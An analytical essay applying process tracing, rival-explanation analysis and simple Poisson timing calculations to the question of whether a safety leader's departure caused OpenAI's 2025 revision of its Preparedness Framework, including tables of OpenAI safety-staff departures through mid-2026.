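# Did a safety leader's departure cause an AI company's policy change? Process tracing with few cases

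## Why a departure followed by a policy change is hard to interpret

Around late March 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as OpenAI's head of preparedness and joined a health care team at the company. He had led the staff who check whether OpenAI's models could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a revised version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs those checks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the two events together, which makes the departure look like the cause of the revision.

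When an AI company changes a policy after a safety leader leaves, the two events may be causally connected. Finding out whether they are requires identifying the cause of a single event. Political scientists and historians have worked on such questions for decades, because wars and revolutions also provide few cases to compare. Their methods apply to AI companies too, provided the researcher knows something about the companies' policies and who has the power to change them.

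### Safety frameworks and who can change them

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had some kind of framework by December 2025, and nine of them set capability thresholds.

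A threshold works as an if-then promise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards against misuse are in place. If a model could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a participant in METR's early work describes the purpose as creating a forcing function, because a company that has publicly said a certain model is unsafe to train without certain protections has a reason to build them quickly.

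A company can rewrite its own promises, which weakens them. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. These rules lead companies to publish more official reasons, which are useful evidence but may not give the whole cause.

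A safety leader usually has input into a policy revision, but someone else makes the decision. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023), the Preparedness team or any other team writes a case for a change, with proposed wording and the evidence for and against. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the case, and its chair forwards it to the company's leadership. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Leadership can also act without the committee, which has no power to "filibuster". The 2025 version keeps roughly this order. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet newer laws, lists the Head of Preparedness as one of seven parties who may propose an update to it. Under the Anthropic policy that METR excerpted in 2025, by contrast, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling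 Officer propose changes and the board approves them.

When a head of preparedness leaves, the company loses an advocate and perhaps a drafter. The post never carried a veto, so anyone who thinks the departure mattered has to think that this person's arguments, drafts or standing with the chief executive would have changed the policy text.

### Why people suspect a link

The suspicion predates Candela. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI smarter than humans, resigned, and Fortune (2024) asked whether the company's safety team was gradually emptying out. Leike publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, Candela's predecessor. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". The pattern continued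 in July 2026, when The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving as the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader.

It is reasonable to suspect that a safety leader's departure contributed to a later policy change. A safety framework can slow a company down, since tests take time and a threshold can delay a product. Many employees would prefer lighter commitments, and only a few have the job of defending the existing ones. When one of those few leaves, the company should be more likely to loosen its commitments.

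But the 2025 case may also have a more ordinary explanation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, so the revision may be partly Candela's own work. Whether the framework became weaker or stronger is also debatable. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk, while OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing the risks that remained. These claims can both be true because they concern different clauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so loosely worded that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them, which also makes it hard to tell when a commitment has been weakened.

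### "After" and "because of"

Inferring that one event caused another just because it came first is the post hoc fallacy. A cause must come before its effect, so the order of events can rule out a causal claim, but it can't establish one because several different causal histories can produce the same order.

OpenAI might have planned the revision months before and published it on the same day in the same words even if Candela had stayed, which would make the order of events a coincidence. The two events may also have a common cause. An executive who wants to reorganise safety work might move its leader in March and approve a new policy in April, and the spokesperson did mention a recent restructuring to Obsolete. The revision could even have caused the departure, despite its later date, if a safety leader learned in February that the company meant to weaken its framework, lost the argument,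 and was gone before the new text was public.

The order of the two announcements may differ from the order in which the decisions were made. OpenAI published the framework on 15 April but had made the choices in it earlier, on days that no public document records. Candela's move became public about three weeks after it happened.

### Why counting cases doesn't settle it

When one case leaves the cause in doubt, researchers usually collect more cases. The philosopher David Hume tied causation to constant conjunction, the regular occurrence of one kind of event together with another. According to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015), this idea has strongly influenced thinking about causal explanation for two hundred years. A statistician would apply it by counting how often policy changes follow departures and how often they occur without them.

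Safety frameworks have had few revisions to study. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That makes eight revisions, six of which changed the version number only after the decimal point. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was only its second. Meta and Cohere were still on their first versions at the time of METR's December 2025 survey.

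These few revisions also don't count as separate experiments, because the companies read each other's policies. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that its new reports parallel ones in Anthropic's updated policy and that a framework from Meta had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. If one company's revision helps prompt another's, the two provide less evidence than two independent revisions would.

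Departures are also not randomly assigned. In a drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the patients who get it resemble, on average, those who don't, and a later difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Safety leaders leave because of disputes, reorganisations or better offers, and some of the same pressures lead companies to rewrite their policies. Even if departures and policy changes were perfectly correlated across all twelve companies, a common cause could explain both.

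Even careful comparison of two or three companies has limited value. John Stuart Mill, who worked out the logic of such comparisons in the nineteenth century, recognized two of the problems. First, two companies that seem to differ only in whether they lost a safety leader will also differ in ways nobody has thought to list. Second, the same outcome can have different causes, so if one company revised its policy without a prior departure, that does not show that a departure was irrelevant at another. Bennett and Checkel recommend examining each case closely to deal with both problems.

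### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for testing explanations of an outcome in a single case against evidence about the steps that led to it. The term comes from American cognitive psychology of the late 1960s or early 1970s, where it referred to techniques for studying the steps by which a person reaches a decision. In 1979 Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, borrowed it for research on historical events. Stephen Van Evera later sorted possible evidence into four kinds of test, according to how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. Andrew Bennett, George's co-author, connected these tests to probability theory, and David Collier and Henry Brady gave the field its vocabulary for describing evidence.

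George and Bennett explained process tracing with dominoes. Fifty dominoes that had been standing on a table now lie flat. The first may have brought down the last through all the others, or wind or a bump to the table may have knocked them over. The first and last dominoes would be flat either way, so the useful evidence is whether anyone heard a run of clicks and how the dominoes in between are lying. In a case like Candela's, the departure is the first domino and the published text is the last. The evidence in between includes who took over the drafting, whether the wording changed after that, and whether anyone who might have objected was still involved. A reorganisation could have caused both the departure and the policy change, just as a bump to the table could knock over all the dominoes.

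Brady and Collier distinguish data-set observations from causal-process observations. A *data-set observation* is a set of scores for one case, such as a spreadsheet row recording that OpenAI had a departure in 2025 and revised its policy within a month. That row would be identical whether the departure caused the revision, a reorganisation caused both, or the timing was a coincidence. A *causal-process observation* is a fact about context, process or mechanism within the case. A hypothetical example is a draft from early February 2025 in which a disputed clause is already missing. Such a draft would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the departure caused that clause's removal, because Candela was still in post when it was removed.

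Studying a single case can still be informative because, as Bennett and Checkel emphasize, the value of evidence depends mainly on how well it separates rival explanations. They hold that one piece of evidence, if it separates them sharply enough, can bring together people who began with opposite views. Some of the best evidence of this kind does not itself affect the outcome. They compare it to the dye a doctor injects before a scan, which shows where the blood is flowing without changing the flow. What an executive says privately about the reasons for a decision can be evidence of this kind.

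Tracing the causes of a revised safety framework is somewhat harder than the detective work to which writers on process tracing often compare their method. Bennett and Checkel liken a researcher working backwards from an outcome to a homicide investigator piecing together a victim's last hours, and Van Evera's examples of the tests include whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. Teachers of the method have built an exercise around the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a stable dog does nothing on the night a racehorse disappears, which suggests that the dog knew whoever took it. A murder detective can get a warrant and usually knows that there is a culprit to find. A researcher can't get a warrant, and the policy change may have resulted from half a dozen causes combined, with most of the evidence on the company's own servers.

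One old objection to process tracing is that it never ends, because critics can always demand smaller steps between any two steps in a process. Bennett and Checkel grant that there is no infallible rule for where to stop, but reply that researchers can still give good reasons for stopping where they do. A more practical danger is that a researcher keeps adjusting an explanation until it fits. Bennett and Checkel advise researchers to search widely for rival explanations, to be as tough on those as on the one they favour, and to draw from each adjusted explanation a new prediction about evidence that nobody has yet seen. Checkel once did this with international organisations, using interviews and documents to predict how members of small groups would influence one another. Meeting minutes that had been secret later confirmed the predictions. A researcher could similarly predict what an AI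 company's internal emails will show before a court releases them.

Even a successful study of one case would show only that one departure mattered to one revision, and would leave open whether departures generally loosen safety frameworks. It is still hard to establish that a departure helped cause a revision. The claim can be defensible without being proven, but it needs evidence from inside the case that would be surprising if the departure had made no difference, and that someone who prefers a rival explanation would struggle to explain.

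## Stating the claim, its rivals and the steps between cause and effect

"The departure led to the weakening" is too vague to test. It could mean that OpenAI released the new framework a few weeks earlier because of Candela's move, or that OpenAI would still be tracking its models' powers of persuasion if Candela had stayed. Evidence that settles the first claim may not help with the second.

### Fixing the outcome

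A revision can make many changes, so the outcome to explain should be the change to a single clause. OpenAI listed twelve key changes at the back of its 2025 framework, some of which scaled back the earlier policy while others added to it. The company dropped persuasion from its Tracked Categories, the capabilities it measures before a release and prepares safeguards against. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a new tier, Research Categories, for capabilities that need more study, and it gave safety drills a lower priority. But it also gave AI self-improvement its own category and introduced written reports on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It would be surprising if all these changes had one cause.

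Under the old framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk and graded models on it. The new framework leaves persuasion out, and the company handles it instead through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI explained that the framework now covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. The outcome to explain is then that on 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a framework that no longer required it to measure persuasion before a release. It is better not to call this a "weakening", because whether the change made anyone less safe is a separate question, and people who disagree about it can still investigate the cause together.

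The exact wording matters because a clause can record a compromise. Another part of the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. A newspaper might shorten this to "OpenAI may lower its safeguards if rivals do". But the company must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done so, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and stay more protective than the competitor. If a safety leader fought over this clause, those conditions could be what the leader won before leaving. A researcher working from the newspaper's version would miss that possibility. Wang (2026) argues more generally that an outcome's features can help in evaluating a claim about its cause. For example, a clause that repeats a sentence from a policy team's memo probably drew on that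 memo.

The researcher also has to decide which alternatives to compare the outcome with. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, borrows the term "contrast space" for this set of alternatives. Persuasion could have stayed a Tracked Category or dropped one tier, as nuclear capabilities did. An explanation of why it didn't stay a Tracked Category might not explain why it left the framework altogether.

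Collier insists on careful description before any causal argument. His example is Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, which she attributes to a taboo that grew out of public horror at the first bombs. Before she could ask whether the taboo restrained anyone, she had to establish that people were horrified, how many were, and that their horror amounted to a taboo. Similarly, an analyst here has to establish that the clause changed, and that the person who left had a view about it, before linking the departure to the change.

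A claim about the clause's date needs different evidence from a claim about its content. The date might depend on a product launch or a legal deadline, so calendars and release plans are useful for the first claim, while drafts are useful for the second. OpenAI promises in the 2025 version to review the framework at least once a year, so a review will often follow a later departure within months. Anyone claiming that the departure changed the date should therefore state when the company would otherwise have published.

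### Five claims of increasing strength

With the clause fixed, "led to" can still mean several things. Here are five of them, with Candela's move and the persuasion clause as the illustration:

1. The departure came first. Candela moved, and then OpenAI published a framework without persuasion in it.
2. Both came from one decision. Executives decided to reorganise safety work, and moving Candela and dropping persuasion were two parts of the plan.
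3. The departure changed the date. OpenAI would have dropped persuasion in the same words, but in some other month.
4. The departure changed the clause. Had Candela stayed, the text on persuasion would have been different, perhaps because persuasion would have become a Research Category.
5. The clause would have stood without the departure. Had Candela stayed, persuasion would still be a Tracked Category.

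A timeline is enough to prove that the departure came first. Showing that both events came from one decision requires evidence about that decision. A shared origin would explain why the events happened so close together without the departure having influenced the policy's text. The shared-origin claim therefore competes with the three claims below it on the list, although it is a stronger claim than that the departure came first.

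If the departure changed only the date, it had an effect, but possibly a small one. A company that drops a clause in April instead of June goes without it for two extra months. Critics of AI companies usually have a larger effect in mind. "After the head of preparedness left, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion" describes only a sequence, but most readers will take it to mean that OpenAI would otherwise have kept tracking persuasion.

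A safety leader's departure can change a policy's text without being the reason the company dropped a clause. Had the leader stayed, they might have been unable to keep persuasion among the Tracked Categories but able to get it into the lower tier. The departure would then have changed the text, even though the company would have dropped the old clause anyway. Testing the claim that the clause would have remained if the leader had stayed takes disciplined reasoning about events that never happened, and is the hardest part of the work.

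It's best to choose a claim before collecting evidence, because one document can support one of these claims but not another. If an executive wrote, "Let's publish before the new head starts," the message would be good evidence that the departure affected the date, but almost no evidence about whether the old head would have objected to the content.

### The rival explanations

A claim also needs specific rivals. "The departure didn't cause it" is a poor rival because it covers dozens of different explanations, and nobody can work out what evidence to expect if it is true. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) reworks a study of how governments tax economic elites, and replaces "the hypothesis is false" with three specific rivals before weighing any evidence. For a revised safety framework, the rivals should include at least the following.

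The person may have resigned because of the planned revision. If so, a draft without the clause should predate the resignation, and there should probably be some sign, in messages to colleagues or in the resignation letter, that the person argued against the revision and lost.

A common cause, such as a reorganisation or a change in company priorities, may have produced both the leader's departure and the policy change. If so, it should also have had effects unrelated to the leader, such as other teams losing staff in the same month or other policies becoming looser. The strongest evidence would be a single memo that covers both events.

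Competition may have caused the revision. Two of the four reasons OpenAI gave for updating its framework in 2025 fit this account: more companies were building advanced models, and OpenAI was releasing its own more often and needed tests that could keep up. If competition explains a clause, we would expect to find that its drafters were discussing a particular rival or release schedule, and that companies that lost no safety leader made similar changes.

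If new regulation caused the change, the policy's wording would probably show it, because lawyers tend to copy a statute's definitions. A legal deadline would also explain the timing, even if the departure had no effect.

If an incident, such as a serious misuse of a model, caused the policy change, the change should be in the part of the framework that failed. An incident is more likely to lead to a stricter clause than a looser one, though an embarrassed company could decide to promise less.

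A new finding about a model's capabilities could also prompt a rewrite. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. It also expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, the higher of its thresholds. A revision after a worrying test result would therefore fit the company's stated plan. If this explanation is right, the test report should predate the new draft and concern the same capability as the changed clause.

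Another rival explanation is that the departing leader wanted the change. People tend to overlook this when they assume the leader defended the clause. It is a real possibility in the 2025 case, because OpenAI said Candela was closely involved in preparing the new framework. If so, the departure would explain at most the date of the change.

OpenAI gave four reasons for the change, none of which involved personnel. This is weak evidence that the departure did not cause the change, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it had dropped a safety commitment once the person defending it was gone.

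### Rivals that can both be true

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Competition could have given executives a reason to drop a clause, and the departure could have removed the person stopping them. Zaks (2017) argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, although the existing advice on process tracing dealt only with those. She classifies the relations between rivals as exclusive, coincident, congruent or inclusive.

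Two explanations are exclusive if they can't both be true. If executives gave final approval to deleting a clause before the person decided to leave, the departure can't have caused the approval. Loosely worded explanations can seem exclusive when they aren't. "The plan drove the person out" and "the departure weakened the clause" can both be true, because a mild plan could drive someone out and then become harsher in that person's absence.

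Coincident explanations are unrelated and can both be true. For example, the departure might explain why the policy dropped persuasion, while competition explains the clause about other companies' safeguards. This relation often means that the researcher has not yet chosen a single clause to explain, and it disappears once they do.

Two explanations are congruent when their causes jointly produce the outcome, as in the story where competition gives the company a motive and the departure removes the obstacle. They are inclusive when one extends the other. "Leadership was cutting back safety work, and eased this person out to drop the clause" includes the simpler claim that the departure led to the deletion, and adds a reason for the departure.

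Zaks reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda Crisis, the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France in Sudan, and found that the same evidence can support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once the relations between rival explanations are considered. These relations matter because researchers weigh evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. If both explanations can be true, evidence for one needn't count against the other, so an email about a competitor doesn't show that the departure was irrelevant.

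What to do about this is in dispute. Zaks holds that Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, needs extensive modification when rivals are compatible, and proposed rules for the different cases. One of them covers two explanations, H1 and H2, that work together, and a clue K that may or may not turn up:

P(K | H1 and H2) = 1 − P(not K | H1) × P(not K | H2)

This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent coins lands heads. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, show that it produces a contradiction when one explanation contains the other. Let H1 be the claim that the departure led to the deletion, and H2 the longer story in which leadership eased the person out for that purpose. H2 includes H1, so "H1 and H2" is just H2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an email has a 50% chance of existing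 under H1 and a 60% chance under H2. The chance under both together must also be 60%, but the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%.

That shows the formula doesn't hold in general. It doesn't affect Zaks's observation that rival explanations, as first stated, usually overlap, which Bennett and colleagues don't really contest. They advise rewriting the rivals until they exclude one another. The example in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) was a rebellion that both greed and grievance might motivate. Bennett and colleagues reply that "greed matters" and "grievance matters" are too vague to predict anything. They offer four replacements: greed is the main motive; grievance is the main motive; each adds separately to the chance of rebellion; or greedy leaders can start a rebellion only where their followers are aggrieved. Only one of these can be true, even though the last two involve both causes.

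The persuasion clause can have the same treatment. For simplicity, the table below takes competition as the only outside pressure.

| Account of why the clause went | What the departure did | Would the clause have stood had the person stayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Some staff had long found the tests a nuisance, and only the person's objections had stopped them. Competition played no part. | Removed the one obstacle | Yes |
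| Competition convinced leadership, which would have overruled the person. | Nothing | No |
| Competition gave leadership a reason, but it would not have acted over the person's objections. | Removed the obstacle to a change that competition had made attractive | Yes |
| Competition had doomed the clause, but the person would have won a softer replacement. | Changed the wording | No |
| Leadership decided to shrink safety work, and that decision cost both the person's job and the clause. | Nothing | No |

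Written this way, the accounts also correspond to the five claims. Someone who argues that "the clause would have stood" has to defend the first or third row, with evidence that fits that row better than the fourth.

Bennett and colleagues suggest starting with simple explanations and adding combined ones only if the evidence calls for them. That order seems wrong for safety frameworks, where the combined explanations belong in the first round. A departure can remove an obstacle, but it gives nobody a reason to rewrite a policy, so any believable account in which it mattered must include someone else's motive. Bennett and colleagues are also a little optimistic that making explanations mutually exclusive usually takes only some attention to wording. To write the table above for a real case, a researcher would need to know a fair amount about who at the company wanted what.

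### From the departure to the new text

The accounts in which the departure mattered share a mechanism. Writing out its steps breaks one large claim into six smaller ones that can be checked against evidence.

| Step | Trace it should leave | Finding that would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The person defended the clause. | Comments on drafts, memos, minutes of meetings | The person never mentioned the clause, or proposed changing it |
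| The person had the power to keep it. | An earlier attempt to change the clause that failed after the person objected | The person objected and lost while still in post |
| The person left. | Dated notice, handover notes, loss of access to drafts | The person went on reviewing drafts from a new job in the company |
| The successor lacked the will or the power to defend it. | A vacancy, a more junior replacement, or the successor's approval of the change | The successor fought for the clause just as hard, with the same standing |
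| Someone reopened the clause. | A proposal, agenda item or new draft dated after the exit | Drafts from before the exit already lacked the clause |
| The approving body accepted the change. | A recommendation, a recorded decision, minutes of any board review | Leadership gave its final approval before the exit |

All six steps have to hold, so the whole chain can be doubtful even when each step is likely. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 53% chance of being true.

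For the first step, documents from the time are much better evidence than recollections, because former colleagues who know what happened later may remember a firmer defence than there was. The departure date that matters is when the person stopped being able to affect the text, which may be earlier or later than the official one. Someone who is reassigned, as Candela was, stays inside the company and may still read drafts, while someone who resigns may lose interest or influence weeks before the last day.

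### Finding out who had the power to keep a clause

Power is the step that outsiders most often take for granted. A job title suggests that a leader had it, but the approval procedure in force when the company made the decision is better evidence. For OpenAI's April 2025 revision, that was the procedure in the 2023 framework. The 2025 framework governs later decisions until a newer version replaces it.

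Under both frameworks, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI Leadership (the chief executive or a designee) decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 rules let the board's Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports. The account of who decides what includes no separate role for a head of preparedness. The closest role is "the safety organization leader", who works with the advisory group to oversee the framework.

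OpenAI's Leadership chooses the group's members and chair, so executives who want to remove a clause may also choose the people who review its removal. Members serve for one year, Leadership may reappoint them, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. A safety leader could therefore lose a seat in the group without leaving the company, and a researcher who looked only at the resignation date would then be studying the wrong event.

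A safety leader has no veto, so "the person had the power to keep the clause" must mean that the chief executive would have followed their advice. The best evidence is a past disagreement between the two, with high stakes for the company, that the safety leader won. If the safety leader lost every such disagreement, the claim that the clause would have stood is very doubtful, however strongly the person felt about it.

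Some of this evidence should exist in writing, because OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports to the advisory group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, but it isn't clear that the summary would cover the group's advice about the framework itself. Inaction by the board committee would be hard to interpret, since its members may have agreed with the change or may never have discussed it.

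### How complete the chain has to be

Few researchers will document all six steps, and methodologists disagree about how much that matters. David Waldner, in a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's book, sets a high bar that he calls the completeness standard. The researcher draws a causal graph, a diagram of steps that lead from the cause to the outcome and are together sufficient to produce it. The researcher then matches each step to actual events in the case, which Waldner calls an event-history map. The researcher must also identify the mechanism that connects each step to the next and have evidence that it operated. Finally, the rival explanations must fail, either in direct tests or because they can't meet the same conditions.

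Waldner worries that researchers can test hypotheses without tracing any process. He imagines an explanation with three rivals, each of which fails a test it had to pass. The explanation is then accepted by elimination, although nobody has examined the steps between the cause and the outcome. Someone could easily do the same here by ruling out competition, regulation and an incident, then concluding that the departure caused the policy change, without ever discovering that the departed leader had no opinion about the clause.

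He also separates the steps from the mechanisms that connect them. "The person left" and "someone reopened the clause" are steps. The mechanism connecting them might be that a product manager who had expected a fight no longer does. *Process Tracing Methods*, by Beach and Pedersen, similarly describes mechanisms as entities that engage in activities. In practice, this means stating who did what at each step, as in "the chair withdrew the proposal after the head of preparedness objected" rather than "safety influence declined." A researcher can then look for the withdrawn proposal.

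We can know that a cause works without knowing how. Waldner's example is willow bark, which people used as a medicine for millennia before anyone could explain why it relieved pain. They could learn that it worked from a great many patients. Far fewer safety leaders have left AI companies, so most of the evidence that a departure affected policy will have to come from evidence about how it did so.

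Waldner's discussion of two studies of democracy shows how a causal account can miss an earlier cause. Gerard Alexander argued that Spain's right turned against democracy in the 1930s because it saw the left as a threat, and accepted democracy in the 1970s because it no longer did. Waldner admires the evidence but points out that Alexander declined to explain why the left became more moderate. Something earlier might have shaped both the right's fears and the fate of the regime. An account that begins with the safety leader's departure has the same gap if it doesn't explain why the leader left. A reorganisation, for example, could have caused both the departure and the policy change.

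Elisabeth Wood's study of El Salvador shows why it is useful to ask how a cause produced its effect. Wood argued that the insurgency there led to democracy by transforming the economy so that elites no longer depended on repressed farm labour. Without this economic effect, she argued, an insurgency would not have led to democracy. A safety leader's exit could change policy in more than one way. The clause might lose its defender, or half the team might follow the leader out and leave the company unable to run the tests that the clause required. The second could happen without a reluctant successor, and it would leave evidence in staffing records more than in drafts.

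The objection to all this is the amount of work it takes. Frank Schimmelfennig, in the same book, defends what he calls efficient process tracing, in which the researcher works out the mechanism in advance and then checks a few well-chosen points instead of narrating everything. He acknowledges that a researcher may accept an explanation too early because it did well at the first point checked, or skip a link that looked uncontroversial but was broken. Bennett and colleagues ask for less detail than Beach and Pedersen do. They consider a hypothesis specific enough once a researcher can "mentally inhabit" the world it describes and judge how likely each piece of evidence would be in that world. Waldner himself leaves Barrington Moore's history of dictatorship and democracy out of his review because it is difficult to extract a causal graph from it, but he adds that his standard isn't the only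 measure of a work's value.

When most of a case's documents are on a company's servers, Waldner's standard is more useful as a checklist than as a condition for drawing any conclusion. A researcher who drafts the full chain at least knows which links are guesses. Schimmelfennig's advice then helps the researcher focus on the links where the rival explanations differ. Almost every explanation will include the person leaving and leadership approving the new text. It would be much more informative to find that an earlier attempt to remove the clause was abandoned because the person objected, especially if the next attempt began only after the person had gone. If leadership would have overruled the person anyway, it is hard to explain why it didn't do so the first time, unless something else happened in between, such as a competitor's release.

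## How much the timing alone can show

Candela's move came about three weeks before OpenAI published its revised framework. A researcher can work out how surprising that timing is before looking for drafts and memos. It would be a striking coincidence if safety leaders seldom left the company, but if one leaves every few months, most revisions will come within a few months of a departure, whatever caused them.

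### The chance of a departure before any revision

Suppose that departures happen at an average rate of r a year, at random and independently of one another, and that the researcher looks at a window of w years before the revision. Cut the window into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rw/n of containing a departure, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − rw/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rw). The chance of at least one departure in the window is therefore:

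P(at least one departure) = 1 − exp(−rw)

A company that loses four safety leaders a year on average has a 63% chance of a departure in any three months and an 86% chance in any six. For a company that loses one a year, the chances are 22% and 39%.

Statisticians call events that arrive in this way a Poisson process. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) uses the same assumption to study whether floods trigger epidemics. That problem also involves two lists of dates and a suspicion that events on one list cause events on the other.

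These chances give a likelihood ratio for the timing. Suppose a departure within the three months before the revision is certain if the causal claim is true. The ratio is then 1/0.63, or about 1.6, at the company that loses four leaders a year, and 1/0.22, or about 4.5, at the company that loses one. Someone who thought the causal claim was 20% likely beforehand would raise that to 28% at the high-turnover company and 53% at the other. Both ratios are upper limits, because a departure might take longer than three months to affect a policy. If a departure in the window were only 70% likely under the causal claim, the ratio at the high-turnover company would fall to 1.1, and the timing would barely change the estimate.

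### Counting OpenAI's departures

The rate depends on who counts as a safety leader, so the researcher needs a rule. Under a reasonable rule for OpenAI from May 2024 to August 2026, an event occurs when someone who leads a safety team or safety research leaves, or when the company moves that person to other work or dissolves the team. People who leave together as their team dissolves count as one event. The researcher dates each event to the month the person stopped doing the job, if anyone has reported it, and leaves out events the company denies.

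Obsolete lists the departures up to March 2025. Gizmodo and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* supply the later ones.

| Month | Person | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever | Both left, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI reassigned its head of preparedness |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | The alignment lead left for Anthropic |
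| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | The senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI resigned, and OpenAI disbanded his team |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | The head of safety systems left |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | The head of preparedness moved to a health care team |
| December 2025 | Andrea Vallone | The leader of safety research on mental health left |
| February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI disbanded his Mission Alignment team and made him "chief futurist" |
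| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | The head of safety systems left |

That makes nine departures in 28 months, or 3.9 a year.

Four more events are borderline, all from the summer of 2026. Achiam resigned in July, but by then he no longer led a safety team. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July, and the departure of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, became public in August. The fourth event is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

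A researcher could also count more narrowly, and include only the heads of preparedness, or only them and the heads of safety systems. The choice makes a large difference:

| Who counts | Departures | Rate per year | Chance in three months | Chance in six months | Likelihood ratio, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of preparedness | 2 | 0.9 | 19% | 35% | 5.2 |
| Heads of preparedness and of safety systems | 4 | 1.7 | 35% | 58% | 2.9 |
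| Leaders of any safety team | 9 | 3.9 | 62% | 85% | 1.6 |
| The same, plus the borderline events | 13 | 5.6 | 75% | 94% | 1.3 |

The timing looks most impressive with the narrowest list of departures, but that list has only two, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 a year.

The best rule is probably the one that fits the causal claim. If the claim is that someone with influence over the framework stopped defending a clause, the list should contain people who had that influence. OpenAI lets both the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness propose updates to its companion framework, which gives some support to the list of four. But a critic who would have told the same story if Schulman or Brundage had left in March 2025 is in effect using the list of nine.

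The analysis needs a rule for who counts as a safety leader, because journalists' lists can leave out relevant people or include too many. Gizmodo's timeline, which defines safety leadership loosely, leaves out Mądry, Schulman, Weng and Candela. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that no safety leader left in the three months before the 2025 revision. Fortune (2024) named several researchers among the resignations that a former colleague said had decimated OpenAI's safety staff. If a list included ordinary staff like these and departures were frequent, almost any policy change would closely follow one. At twelve departures a year, 95% of three-month windows would contain at least one.

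The rate also depends on when the count starts. Two famous people left in May 2024, which makes it a natural starting point, but starting a count at an event inflates the rate. If the count starts on 18 December 2023, when OpenAI published its first framework, the rate for the list of nine falls to 3.3 departures a year, and the chance of at least one in a three-month window falls to 57%. This assumes nobody has overlooked an earlier departure.

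### Counting revisions

There are far fewer policy changes to count than departures, with only one full revision of the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published the companion Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 but left the older framework in force, so the companion is better described as a new document than a revision. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but that promise did not change any of the framework's clauses.

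Change-tracking software can't determine which updates count as policy changes. ConductAtlas (2026), an automatic tracker, logged an update to the Frontier Governance Framework on 11 August 2026, but only a featured article on the web page had changed. California's SB 53 doesn't help either, because it applies to any "material modification" without defining the term (DLA Piper, 2025).

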